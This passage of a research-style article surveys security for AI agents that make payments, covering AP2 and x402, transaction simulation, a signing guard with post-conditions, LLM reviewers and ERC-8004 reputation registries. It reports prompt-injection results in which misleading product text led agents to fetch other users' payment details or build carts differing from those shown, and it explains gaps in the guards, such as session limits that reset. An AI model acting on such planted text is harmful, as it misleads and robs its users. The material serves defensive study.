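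The signatures don't show how the agent chose among the offers it saw. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security test of AP2, similarly found that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what is executed but no control over how the agent decides. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured the consequences by placing misleading text in product descriptions and testing the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default.

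In 90 percent of tests, the text led the agent to fetch another user's payment details. In 56 percent, the agent built a valid cart that differed from the one it had shown the user. In a third set of tests, a single factual claim about stock or a product's lineage led the agent to choose a more expensive item 73.3 percent of the time. The claim contained no instruction for a model to reject, and the cart matched the merchant's listing exactly.

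The factual claim worked on all 17 Google models in the study, but it worked on a model from another company only 1.2 percent of the time. Models can evidently resist it, but Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor vendor predicts which ones do. A human shopper might also pay more after reading that the cheaper product is about to run out. A signed budget limits the damage, and AP2 supports one. However, the sample agent for purchases with the user present left the field for such conditions empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations.

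Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP, which ties each request for payment details to the user's session and compares the cart with the listing the user saw. In their tests it blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It cannot recognise a misleading sales claim, so it asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise. Including a budget in the request makes most of those confirmations unnecessary.

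In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 more broadly. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five system configurations and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. Their tests therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they occur. Even assuming that the cryptography was sound and every participant followed AP2's rules for it, valid signatures did not ensure that a purchase reflected what the user wanted.

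### What an x402 payment proves

An x402 authorisation contains less information than an AP2 mandate. According to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, the payer signs the amount, the recipient, a deadline and a number that prevents reuse. The checks that follow, listed in x402's *Exact Scheme*, confirm that the signature is valid and unexpired, the number is unused, the payer has enough of the right token on the right blockchain, and the amount covers the price. The last step is a trial run of the transfer.

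A seller can therefore confirm that it will receive its money. These checks don't establish whether a person wanted the purchase or whether the seller will deliver anything useful. *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that each payment request also carries text fields for a description and a reason. The reason can be false, because the protocol doesn't check it. It can also expose private information, such as a name or email address, to both the seller and the facilitator, because the protocol doesn't encrypt it.

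x402 explicitly leaves the buyer's budget outside its specification. If a seller asks $50 for data normally worth ten cents and the agent agrees, the payment is valid. The limit has to come from the wallet, or from AP2 conditions if the two are used together.

Spending limits don't fix flaws in the payment protocol. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 is "not yet fully secure by construction". *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which used mathematical models to examine x402, AP2 and two similar protocols, found that checking each message separately is not enough. The authorisation, payment and service have to match across every participant and step. For example, a valid payment of ten cents doesn't entitle the buyer to data that costs a dollar.

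### When a person has to approve

An owner can often tell a foolish $90 purchase from a sensible one, which fixed rules can't do. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that human approval protects the wallet only if the owner approves on a device the agent cannot operate, and that this condition alone is not sufficient. The device should also show the full address, amount and function from the transaction itself, because an agent that has misunderstood a payment will describe it wrongly.

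If an agent bought data 300 times a day at ten cents a time, and each approval took ten seconds, the owner would spend 50 minutes a day approving $30 of payments. A daily cap protects the same money without interrupting the owner. Approvals can also wait for hours while the owner is asleep, even if a price is moving.

Frequent requests also turn approval into a habit. Suppose an owner who has become used to approving still catches nine out of ten bad requests. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

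1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance is lower if the owner suspends the agent after the first suspicious request and higher if the requests look routine. A wallet therefore still needs a cap that the person approving ordinary payments cannot override with the same click.

Owners can limit manual approval to the decisions where it matters most, such as a payment to a new address, an amount well above normal, a new allowance or a change to the rules. If nobody answers a request, the wallet should normally refuse the action. An agent that manages a loan needs an exception, because the lender could sell the collateral before the owner responds. The owner can authorise the agent in advance to add up to $500 of collateral to that one loan contract, and require approval for any withdrawal.

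## Checking a transaction's effects before and during execution

A transaction that stays within every spending limit can still cause a loss, because a call to a smart contract may do more than its name suggests. Before signing, an agent's software can simulate the transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain's current state and reading what the wallet would send and receive. If a fake pool quotes a fair price for 10 ETH but would pay out only 1 percent of it, the simulated balance shows the shortfall. The software also has to check the wallet's allowances, because granting one does not change the balance.

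*ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that use blockchains, makes simulation mandatory. The model that proposes transactions has no access to the private key and must plan again if the simulation shows an unsafe result. A transaction that passes goes through another filter, and the user then sees a plain-language preview of its effects and fee before any request for a signature. Alqithami calls preview and simulation the last defence before an irrevocable step. He recommends pairing them with a signer that refuses anything they have not validated, and logging each proposal, simulation result and decision so the owner can trace errors.

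Simulating a vote is less informative, because it shows only that the blockchain would record the vote. The harm comes later, if the proposal passes and moves the DAO's money. *Mind the Gap* (2026) presents software that simulates what a proposal would do if it passed, to catch proposals whose code does not match their description. Running a proposal's code directly often fails, because many DAOs let only certain accounts trigger it, or only under certain conditions. The software therefore uses past transactions to infer who votes and how the DAO carries out its decisions, then simulates the whole process for the pending proposal on a copy of Ethereum. It needs only public data, so an agent could use it while voting is still open.

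### The gap between simulation and execution

A simulation uses the blockchain's state at the moment of the check, but the transaction runs seconds or minutes later. By then other trades may have moved the price, a token's owner may have raised its transfer fee, or a proxy contract's owner may have replaced the code behind it. These changes, called state drift, can result from ordinary trading or be caused by an attacker.

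ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft of this kind from a person rather than an AI agent. A website offered a small amount of ETH to claim, and the victim's wallet simulated the claim and showed a tiny gain. The attackers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later the victim signed the transaction, which took 143.45 ETH, worth about $460,000. Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto*, published on 10 January 2025, also reports the attack. SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* attributes the figure to ScamSniffer, which offers protection against such attacks, so the article does not independently confirm it.

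A second simulation just before signing would probably have exposed the trap, because the contract had already changed by then. ScamSniffer recommends that wallets refresh their simulations and warn users about old ones. An agent's software can do this easily, since it can sign within a second of the check. Refreshing shortens the time between simulation and execution but doesn't eliminate it, so an attacker can still wait until the signed transaction is in the queue and change the contract then.

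### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Closing the gap requires checking the result while the transaction runs. Exchanges have long offered a simple post-condition, a minimum amount that a swap must return. If the pool pays less, the swap fails and the user keeps the original tokens. This protects an agent only weakly, because the agent normally sets the minimum itself and may set it to zero if deceived. The minimum also covers only one token in one swap.

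*Proof-Gated Signing*, a preprint of September 2026 by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, moves this job to separate software, called the guard, and extends it to the whole wallet. The agent can propose any transaction, but only the guard can sign for the smart-contract wallet that holds the money. For each proposal, the guard and the wallet take these steps:

1. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain.
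2. It reads the effects on the wallet: the change in each asset it tracks, the allowances left behind, the amounts that payees received and the ownership of any contracts the wallet owns.
3. It refuses the transaction if money would go to a personal account outside the allowlist, if an untrusted contract would keep an allowance, if the wallet would lose ownership of a contract, or if a token without a known price would move.
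4. It tests whether the loss would stay within a set limit at every price in a range around the oracle's price.
5. It derives post-conditions. The wallet may not send more of any asset than in the simulation, must receive at least 99 percent of what it received there, and may not lose any other tracked asset. The guard then checks that every result within these bounds also satisfies the loss limit.
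6. It signs the transaction together with the post-conditions. The wallet records its balances, runs the transaction, compares the balances and cancels everything if a post-condition fails.

The trade and the final comparison run in one transaction, so nobody can change the blockchain between them. The post-conditions also cover allowances, contract ownership and what each payee receives.

For the price tests, the guard uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would break a rule. If the solver finds any, the guard can report them to the agent as the reason for its refusal. If the solver shows that there are none, the rule holds throughout the price ranges. Ghosh acknowledges that this rule doesn't need a solver, since the largest loss always occurs at the ends of the ranges and simple arithmetic would find it. He uses one so that owners can add more complicated rules later.

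### The loss rule in a sale of 10 ETH

The rule for a single transaction is

L ≤ sV + f

where L is the value of everything that leaves the wallet minus the value of everything that arrives, not counting payments to approved payees. V is the value that leaves, again without approved payments. In the tests s was 3 percent and f was $25, so a transaction could lose up to 3 percent of the value it sent out, plus $25 that makes room for costs on small trades.

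Suppose the wallet sells 10 ETH when the oracle gives $2,500 for ETH and $1 for USDC, and the simulation returns 24,800 USDC. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the guard sets the minimum at

0.99 × 24,800 = 24,552 USDC

The guard allows for an error of 0.5 percent in each price. The sale looks worst if ETH is really worth $2,512.50 and USDC only $0.995. At those prices, a sale that returns the minimum loses

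L = 10 × 2,512.50 − 24,552 × 0.995 ≈ $696

and the limit is

0.03 × 25,125 + 25 ≈ $779

The loss is under the limit, so the guard signs. If a trader then manipulates the pool so that the swap would return 24,000 USDC, the wallet cancels it and keeps its 10 ETH, though it still pays the transaction fee. A swap that would return 24,600 USDC goes through, and the owner gets 200 USDC less than simulated. An attacker who reads the minimum in the public queue can aim to take the full margin, which is 248 USDC here. A smaller tolerance would reduce the possible theft but would cancel more honest trades when the price moves.

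The price margins make the rule stricter than it looks. The guard refuses to sign if the simulated sale returns less than about 24,469 USDC, although a sale at that threshold would lose only about 2.1 percent at the oracle's prices. Between 24,469 and about 24,716 USDC, it signs only with the tolerance removed, so any fall in the price cancels the sale.

A second limit applies to the whole session. The guard adds up the losses from all the agent's transactions and blocks any transaction that could push the total above $5,000.

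### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard on a simulated blockchain, where the wallet held about $1.85 million. He wrote 14 types of attack and 12 types of harmless activity and ran ten versions of each with random amounts, which made 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones. He judged harm independently of the guard's rules, counting a scenario as harmful if, without any defence, money reached the attackers' accounts or was destroyed, or if the wallet lost ownership of its vault.

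| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 (100%) | $12.18 million |
| Simulation with the guard's rules, no post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Guard without payee checks | 121 (86.4%) | 117 (97.5%) | $80,000 |
| Full guard | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

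State drift accounts for the whole difference between simulation and the full guard. In 50 scenarios, the attacker acted after the check, for example by raising a token's fee or replacing a pool's code, and simulation alone missed every one. With post-conditions, the wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker knew the post-conditions and tried to trade ahead of the agent without violating them, but the pool's 0.3 percent fee on each trade left no profit. Without the guard, the same attacker took $13,300 to $32,300 each time. Ghosh notes that this result depends on the pool's depth, the trade sizes and the tolerance.

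Checking only the wallet's own balance misses one type of drift. The agent paid a supplier in a token whose owner had set the transfer fee to zero before the check and then raised it to between 30 and 90 percent. The wallet sent exactly the simulated amount, but the supplier received only part of it, and only the check on the payee's balance caught this. Ghosh added that check after an audit, which he describes as independent, found that his first version counted the amount sent as the amount paid.

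The allowlist did better than simulation largely because most of the attacks used contracts that were not on the list. It missed 40 drift attacks, all of which the full guard stopped, and it blocked the nine attacks that the guard missed. Using both would therefore have stopped all 140 harmful scenarios in this test. But only 100 of the 120 harmless ones would have passed, because the allowlist blocked every trade at a legitimate pool that was not on the list.

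The guard took about 0.16 seconds per check, and its final comparison added about 41,000 units of computation to a typical transaction. At the fee ETHSKILLS gives, 0.05 billionths of an ETH per unit, and with ETH at $2,500, the added computation costs about half a cent.

These results are evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't estimate how many real attacks it would stop. Ghosh, the sole author, designed both the guard and the test, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The test used simplified markets with a fixed oracle price and scripted attackers, and it did not replay any real thefts. His 95 percent confidence interval of 88 to 97 percent is also too narrow because it treats the 140 harmful scenarios as independent. They are ten versions each of 14 attacks, and the versions of an attack almost always ended the same way, so the number of independent tests is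 closer to 14.

The test is more credible because three types of attack deliberately targeted the guard's weaknesses and because Ghosh released the code and raw results. Repeating all 1,300 runs gave identical outcomes, which rules out chance variation in the software but does not replace an independent test.

### A language model as reviewer

Another common proposal is to have a second language model review each transaction. Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the user's task and a readable version of the transaction, with known addresses labelled, and asked it to allow or deny the transaction. He then repeated the test with the simulation's results added. Both tests used a subset of 120 scenarios, half of them harmful. The reviewer prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks with or without the simulation results, while the guard prevented 93.3 percent. The table shows the types of attack on which the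 defences differed, with five cases of each.

| Attack | Reviewer | Reviewer with simulation | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Lookalike address | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake pool | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Trades placed around a swap with no minimum | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pool code replaced after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised after the check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Many small losses | 0 | 0 | 1 |

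The simulation exposed the fake pool and raised the share of harmless scenarios that the reviewer allowed from 85 to 98 percent. But with the simulation, the reviewer also approved all five attacks in which the pool's owner later replaced the code, up from two. The simulation had run before the replacement and showed nothing wrong. Three extra approvals in five cases could be chance, and Ghosh tested only one model. Still, it is plausible that the clean result misled the reviewer, which is a reason to tell any reviewer, human or AI, that a simulation describes an earlier state.

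The reviewer could also detect risks that the guard's rules do not cover. Without the simulation, it rejected every large swap with no minimum, before any attacker had acted. It also rejected the harmless versions of these swaps, which is reasonable caution but would interrupt the agent's work. On these results, a reviewer can supplement the guard but is a poor replacement for it.

Ghosh's test with live agents supports the same division of work. The two Claude models rejected most of the misleading material, but both proposed a deposit into the fake bridge. The deposit looked like an ordinary bridge transaction, which gave them little reason to reject it. The guard refused it only because value left the wallet and nothing came back. It would refuse a deposit into a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had approved that bridge beforehand.

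### What the guard leaves uncovered

All nine of the guard's failures came from one attack, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps at a pool that underpaid it. Each swap lost about 1.8 percent, which the rule permits. The session limit held the attacker's gain to about $4,500 to $4,800, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard. However, the limit resets with each session, so if the software opened a new session every day, the same attack could take up to $150,000 in a month.

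Tightening the session limit would block more harmless transactions, because ordinary fees and price movements also count towards it. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, 183 of the 200 passed. Three sessions reached the limit after 23 to 31 transactions and could not complete all 40. When pool prices could drift from the oracle's fixed price, only 155 passed. Ghosh suggests letting the limit grow with trading volume.

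The guard checks only transactions, so it misses x402 payments, which a daily cap can also miss. It also misses permits, which are signed messages that grant an allowance without a transaction from the wallet. An owner has to block the signatures for both or check them separately. The guard gives no protection if the agent holds any key that the wallet accepts without the guard's checks.

The calculation omits some assets, such as NFTs and deposits that the guard cannot value. The guard blocks transfers of tokens without a known price. That rule would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its 52 million tokens, but it would also have stopped the agent from buying any, so it suits a wallet that deals in a few established currencies.

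Finally, the guard can correctly enforce a bad policy or use bad data. If the oracle reports ETH at half its real price, the loss rule will approve a sale at half price. The guard can also allow harmful transactions if the owner sets s too high or approves a dishonest payee. Cancelling transactions can cause harm too, because an attacker can keep moving a price so that the agent's trades fail and waste fees. In a crash, the agent may be unable to sell because the price falls by more than 1 percent between check and execution.

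### Post-conditions in other systems

The Stacks blockchain itself enforces post-conditions, which are limits that an application attaches to a transaction. The wallet shows these limits to the user, and the network cancels the transaction if a contract breaks them. In the documentation's example, a user agrees to donate 5 STX, the network's currency, and the transaction fails because the contract tries to take 100. By default, the network also cancels any transfer that the limits do not mention, which is awkward for complex trades in which tokens pass through several contracts. A newer mode, which Stacks dates to March 2026, addresses this by restricting only what leaves the signer's account.

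These limits apply to sending, and Hiro's *Post-conditions* warns that they cannot guarantee that tokens arrive. For the sale of 10 ETH, such a condition could require the pool to send at least 24,552 USDC, but not that the USDC reach the agent's wallet. The application also writes the conditions, so an application that is malicious or relies on false information can make them too loose.

Owners of MetaMask smart accounts can attach conditions when they delegate spending power to another key. According to MetaMask's *Delegation Toolkit documentation*, one condition requires the wallet's balance to rise or fall by a stated amount. MetaMask warns that its conditions "do not guarantee a final state". *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024), an audit by Consensys Diligence, gives one reason. Two similar conditions for NFTs compare the balance before and after a transaction, but a contract called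 in between may start a separate action that changes the same balance. For example, withdrawing an NFT the owner had deposited elsewhere could make it look as if a purchase had delivered one. Consensys Diligence rated the problem minor and advised users not to rely on balance changes alone. A guard that compares balances could have the same weakness if the wallet has deposits that the guard doesn't track.

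*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding such checks to Ethereum itself. The draft proposal depends on another change to Ethereum's transactions. It would let a wallet add a final, read-only step to a transaction that can inspect every change the transaction made to balances, stored data and code. If this step failed, the network would undo the main part of the transaction but still charge the fee, because otherwise an attacker could make validators do unlimited work without paying.

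The proposal's security advice applies to every kind of post-condition. The final step should use values fixed at signing, as Ghosh's guard does, rather than a price looked up after the trade, because the trade itself may have moved that price. No post-condition can stop a contract from using an earlier allowance in a separate transaction. A check on USDC alone still protects the USDC, so Forshtat and colleagues go too far, if taken literally, when they say that wallets should treat an incomplete check as no better than none. However, an owner who sees a passed check may well assume that it covered everything.

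### What "provably" covers

*Proof-Gated Signing* proves that if a transaction completes, the loss in tracked assets is within the rule's limit for every price in the range, each credited payee has received at least the stated amount, the checked allowances are no larger than in the simulation, and the wallet still owns its contracts. This holds no matter how the blockchain changed after the check. The proof assumes that the guard and wallet work correctly, the tokens report true balances, the real price is within the range, and the policy expresses what the owner wants.

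*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system for checking the actions of AI agents in general, and does not deal with blockchains. The agent must state each action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount. Ordinary software translates this into logic, and a solver checks it against the system's current state and a list of rules. If the action contradicts a rule, the system blocks it. The paper proves that no sequence of permitted actions can break the written rules, provided that every action passes through the check, the agent cannot alter the rules, and each action does exactly what its description says.

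The last assumption is reasonable for a bank transfer that the system itself carries out, but it often fails on a blockchain, where the result of a swap depends on other people's contracts and trades. State drift would break the assumption even if the agent's description stayed the same. An owner using the system for swaps would still need post-conditions or an equivalent.

In the main test, agents tried to transfer more than a limit of 500, either by splitting the sum into smaller transfers or by changing the limit. With five models, the system blocked every such attempt and allowed every legitimate sequence. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A language-model reviewer's accuracy ranged from 43 to 100 percent, depending on the model. A simple rule checker scored 50 percent with four of the five models, but it checked each transfer separately, so it could not detect split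 payments. An ordinary cap on the running total would also have caught the split transfers, so the result is stronger evidence for tracking earlier payments than for using a solver.

The system was also fast, taking 0.44 milliseconds per decision, though that counts only the solver's work. In a second test, an agent read confidential data on an isolated network, then tried to send it to the public internet. A rule blocking any session that had read such data held for all 12 steps. Wu and colleagues present both tests as illustrations of the mechanism and say the proof rules out only violations of the written rules. An agent can still do harm if the owner forgets to write a rule against it.

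Neither guard has been tested on real traffic. *Mind the Gap* comes closer by simulating actual proposals on Ethereum, but it detects misleading proposals rather than controlling what a wallet signs. Stacks enforces its post-conditions on real transactions, though its documentation gives no measure of the losses they have prevented. Ghosh considers it most important to measure how often real transactions drift between simulation and execution. Without that measurement, an owner cannot tell how many thefts a 1 percent tolerance would prevent or how many legitimate trades it would cancel.

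## Shared registries, warnings and responsibility for losses

The checks described so far protect one wallet at a time, and they don't settle who pays after a theft. An owner can limit how much a dishonest seller takes but can't find out alone whether that seller has cheated somebody else. A developer who discovers a false tutorial can delete it, but agents elsewhere may keep loading copies. Even a single company can fail to apply its own correction everywhere, as Supra did when it left Hedera unpatched before the Bonzo Lend theft. Unrelated owners need a shared channel for such corrections that somebody builds and runs.

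### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 addresses the question of who another agent is. It defines three registries, each a smart contract that anyone can read.

| Registry | Who writes what | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone can register an agent and link it to a file with a description and service addresses | Which account controls the entry now, but not who owns the account or whether the service works |
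| Reputation | Any account except the agent's owner and authorised operators can add a number, two labels and a link to evidence | That this account submitted this rating, but not that it ever used the agent |
| Validation | The owner requests a check of the agent's work, and a named validator records a verdict | That this validator gave this verdict, which is worth only as much as the validator's method and independence |

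An entry in the identity registry is an NFT, so its owner can sell it. When the entry changes hands, the contract clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings stay with the entry. A thief could therefore buy a well-rated agent and inherit its reputation. A client's software should check when the last sale took place before relying on old ratings.

In the reputation registry, only the account that submitted a rating can withdraw it, and it stays visible even after being withdrawn. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the guide to a commercial website for browsing the registries, presents this as an advantage over a private platform, whose operator could invent good reviews or delete bad ones. This is a benefit, but it also protects false ratings from deletion.

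A validator might rerun the agent's job, check a mathematical proof that a certain model produced the answer, or check a hardware attestation. None of these checks would expose a false price in the input, because the same input can lead to the same wrong answer. The owner also chooses the validator, so a dishonest owner can choose a friend.

*SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, attributes spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority to ERC-8004. Neither feature appears in the first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), or in a later version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, and both versions leave payments out. *AI agents*, the introduction on Ethereum's website, lists spending limits under smart-contract wallets that follow ERC-4337, so the survey may have confused the two standards. Registering an agent under ERC-8004 does not protect its owner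 against overspending.

### How people use the registries

Registrations have grown quickly since Xiong and colleagues counted about 170,000 on three blockchains in May. Jin and Chen (2026) analysed 386,665 identities in June in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, and Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) give a total of more than 550,000 by October in *AgentValve*. Part of the difference between the May and October totals may come from additional blockchains, since the standard now runs on 16 networks.

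Many entries are copies or placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 48 percent of the agents that Xiong and colleagues found, and 1 percent of the wallets owned 58.5 percent of those agents. Only 57 percent of agents on the three blockchains had a usable description, and the 50 most common texts accounted for 77 percent of those descriptions. Some bulk registration is legitimate. For instance, the platform Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

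The same study found about 155,000 ratings, 79 percent of them on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote all 29,444 ratings. The ratings are hard to compare because the contract accepts almost any number. Under the label "review", some clients rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while the label "revenues" holds sums of money. An agent that averages all these values may be mixing review scores with sums of money.

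Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the service. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7 to 100 percent include no reference to a payment or task. During the study period, only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base sent anyone a USDC payment of the type x402 uses.

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers under common control by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. These are estimates, because a platform that funds its customers' accounts could make unrelated reviewers look connected, and a careful attacker could avoid detection by funding each account separately. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base with no rating.

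Many of the flagged ratings don't look like advertising. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some reviewers may be automated monitors or may be attacking competitors. The study did not establish whether any client lost money by trusting a false score.

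The validation registry was not in use on any of the three blockchains by mid-May. Withdrawals of ratings also seem to be rare, since *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers the first 10,000 agents there, contains none. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents that were more active on Ethereum had higher adjusted reputations between January and June 2026. This is probably because busy agents have more chances to receive ratings, so the finding is weak evidence that they are honest.

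### A reputation for ten dollars

Suppose an agent has 50 honest ratings that average 50 out of 100, and clients trust only agents with an average of at least 90. With n honest ratings averaging m, the number of top ratings needed to reach a threshold t is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t) = 50 × (90 − 50) / (100 − 90) = 200

At $0.05 each, the 200 ratings cost the attacker $10. If the new reputation attracts one client from whom the attacker steals $5,000, that is 500 times the cost, so the attack is profitable if it succeeds more than once in every 500 attempts.

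The price in this example is realistic. Xiong and colleagues measured a median cost of $0.055 per rating on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. Most agents would need far fewer than 200 ratings because they have few honest ratings to outweigh, and the median agent needed only one. The $5,000 is less typical, since agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70 in total.

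The deployed contract makes the attack easier because it accepts negative ratings and ratings above 100. A single rating of about minus 155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend enforcing a range and using the median, so that one extreme rating can't decide the result. But false ratings can still control the median if they outnumber the honest ones. In the example, adding 51 top ratings to the 50 honest ones would raise the median to 100 at a cost of $2.55.

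Both drafts required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. The deployed contract dropped this requirement, so an agent can no longer block a dissatisfied client's rating, but a competitor can now damage the agent's score without its authorisation. The requirement would not have stopped the $10 attack, since a thief can authorise 200 accounts of their own.

### Deposits, proof of payment and known raters

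One remedy is to make each reviewer lock up a deposit and lose it if somebody proves the rating false. If half of the false ratings are successfully challenged, the deposit in the example has to be about $50 before the attacker can expect to lose money:

200 × 0.5 × $50 = $5,000

An honest client would also have to lock up $50 to review a ten-cent purchase. At 5 percent interest, locking up that deposit for a month would cost the client about 21 cents, roughly twice the price of the purchase, and a mistaken ruling would cost the full $50. ERC-8004 leaves judging disputes to other systems, and a judge can't fairly take a deposit without being able to tell whether the service was good.

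Requiring proof of payment would exclude people who never bought anything, but not a thief who pays an agent the thief controls, because the money comes back. Ling and colleagues estimated a quarter of a cent per x402 payment, so 200 such payments would add about 50 cents to the $10. Weighting ratings by the amount paid doesn't help if the same $1,000 can circulate repeatedly. The payments have to come from independent buyers, which is hard to establish.

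Proof of payment can also be hard to match to an agent. On Base, 669 ratings cited an x402 payment, and in 668 of them the money had gone to one shared escrow contract, which holds payments until a job is finished, so the payment alone doesn't show which agent did the work. Requiring proof of payment also means that honest newcomers can't earn ratings from free trials, and that clients have to publish what they bought.

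Software can also count only ratings from accounts it knows. The registry already lets a client supply a list of reviewers, and another draft standard published by Ethereum would let agents endorse each other or refuse to rely on each other. Ratings from two hundred unknown accounts would then have no effect, but an honest newcomer would also get no credit for ratings from customers the software doesn't know. The website that Quicknode runs takes a milder approach and gives less weight to accounts with little history. According to Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, ratings make up half of an agent's score and resistance to false accounts one fifth. If there is no validation registry, the weight for validation goes to the other components. An agent with perfect ratings and reliability but a zero for resistance to false accounts would then still score 76 out of 100.

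AgentValve replaces the score with a limit on payments. Each agent states how much it will risk on other agents it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these commitments from buyer to seller can cover it. Suppose honest agents have committed a total of $20 to a thief's accounts. The thief can create 10,000 more accounts that vouch for each other, but any payment from an honest agent to these accounts still depends on the same $20 of commitments.

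A payment reserves part of each commitment along its path. Good or neutral feedback releases the reserved amount, and bad feedback removes it permanently. An attacker could pose as a buyer and leave bad feedback to destroy honest agents' commitments. To limit this, AgentValve gives a buyer a path into the honest group only after the buyer pays an honest seller and leaves good feedback. It also limits path length. If a path can have at most four links, an attacker who pays honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of commitments between honest agents.

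Zhang and colleagues proved these bounds and tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 simulated false accounts. Losses stayed within the limit, but they have not tested the prototype in a working market. The proof also assumes an initial group of honest agents whose commitments start the network. A swindler can behave well for months to earn larger commitments, then steal. New sellers must pay a founding agent a fee, which gives the founding group power over who may trade. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for the tiny sums typical of x402.

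### Getting a warning to other agents

A reputation score is of little use against a fraud that began an hour ago, so agents also need warnings they can check automatically. A useful warning would include the blockchain and address, or the hash of a false tutorial, along with the evidence, the time, an expiry date and the publisher's signature. The agent's software would check for warnings whenever it loads a file or prepares a payment. A warning about a withdrawn tutorial could also automatically start the search for leftover notes and allowances.

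Ordinary software, rather than the AI agent, should read warnings, because an attacker could hide instructions to the agent in a warning's free text. The software should use warnings only to block an action or call for review. If a warning could name a replacement contract, anyone who took over the warning list could redirect every subscriber's payments.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's, are written for people and rarely supply an address in time for an agent to avoid it. They can also spread mistakes. Most reports of the breach of 14 Bankr wallets repeated a cause that seems to have originated with Bankrbot itself. A report meant for machines should therefore mark each claim as suspected or confirmed and link to the transaction, which anyone can verify. Victims also need a reason to report, because a company that discloses a theft may lose customers.

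Delay limits how much any list can help. The user in the Pump.fun case lost the money within 30 minutes, so a list updated once a day would have helped only later victims. Querying a live list before each payment reduces the delay, but it reveals to the list's operator whom the agent is about to pay. Checking a downloaded copy keeps that private, but the copy goes out of date.

A faster list also contains more mistakes, because its editors have less time to check reports. A wrongful listing can ruin an honest exchange in a day, and a competitor can try to cause one. Requiring several lists to agree reduces this danger but can delay warnings about real frauds. Suppose three independent lists each include 60 percent of frauds within an hour and wrongly include 1 percent of honest contracts.

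| Rule for blocking | Frauds blocked within an hour | Honest contracts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one list | 94% | 3% |
| At least two lists | 65% | 0.03% |

An owner could have an agent block a transaction automatically when two lists warn about an address, and ask for approval when only one does. However, lists copy from each other, so the same mistake may appear in several. If most wallets buy their warnings from the same few security companies, an intruder at one company could stop thousands of agents from trading, or quietly remove a thief's address. Ethereum's *ERC 8126*, a proposed standard for a shared risk score from 0 to 100, would make agents easier to compare, but it could increase this dependence if everyone takes the score from the same provider. A listed business also needs a way to appeal, and somebody has to pay the people who hear appeals.

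### Who could bear a loss

Suppose an agent follows a false tutorial and sends $5,000 to a thief who can't be found. Several parties contributed to the loss, and each has an argument for not paying.

| Party | Reason to pay | Reason not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chose the agent and gave it authority to spend | Could not inspect its tutorials or settings |
| Operator of the agent | Chose the tools, memory and limits, and could have tested them | The user may have accepted the risk or loosened the limits |
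| Model developer | The model followed a false document | Sells a general model and did not connect it to a wallet |
| Wallet provider | Signed the payment or designed the rules | The payment was correctly authorised and within the rules |

In practice the user bears the loss first and has to persuade somebody else to replace the money. Bankr promised to reimburse the victims of its May breach, but users can't count on every operator to do the same. The operator is often best placed to prevent such losses, since it chooses the defences. That is an argument for making operators pay, at least when they left out a basic check, though a small operator may not have the money.

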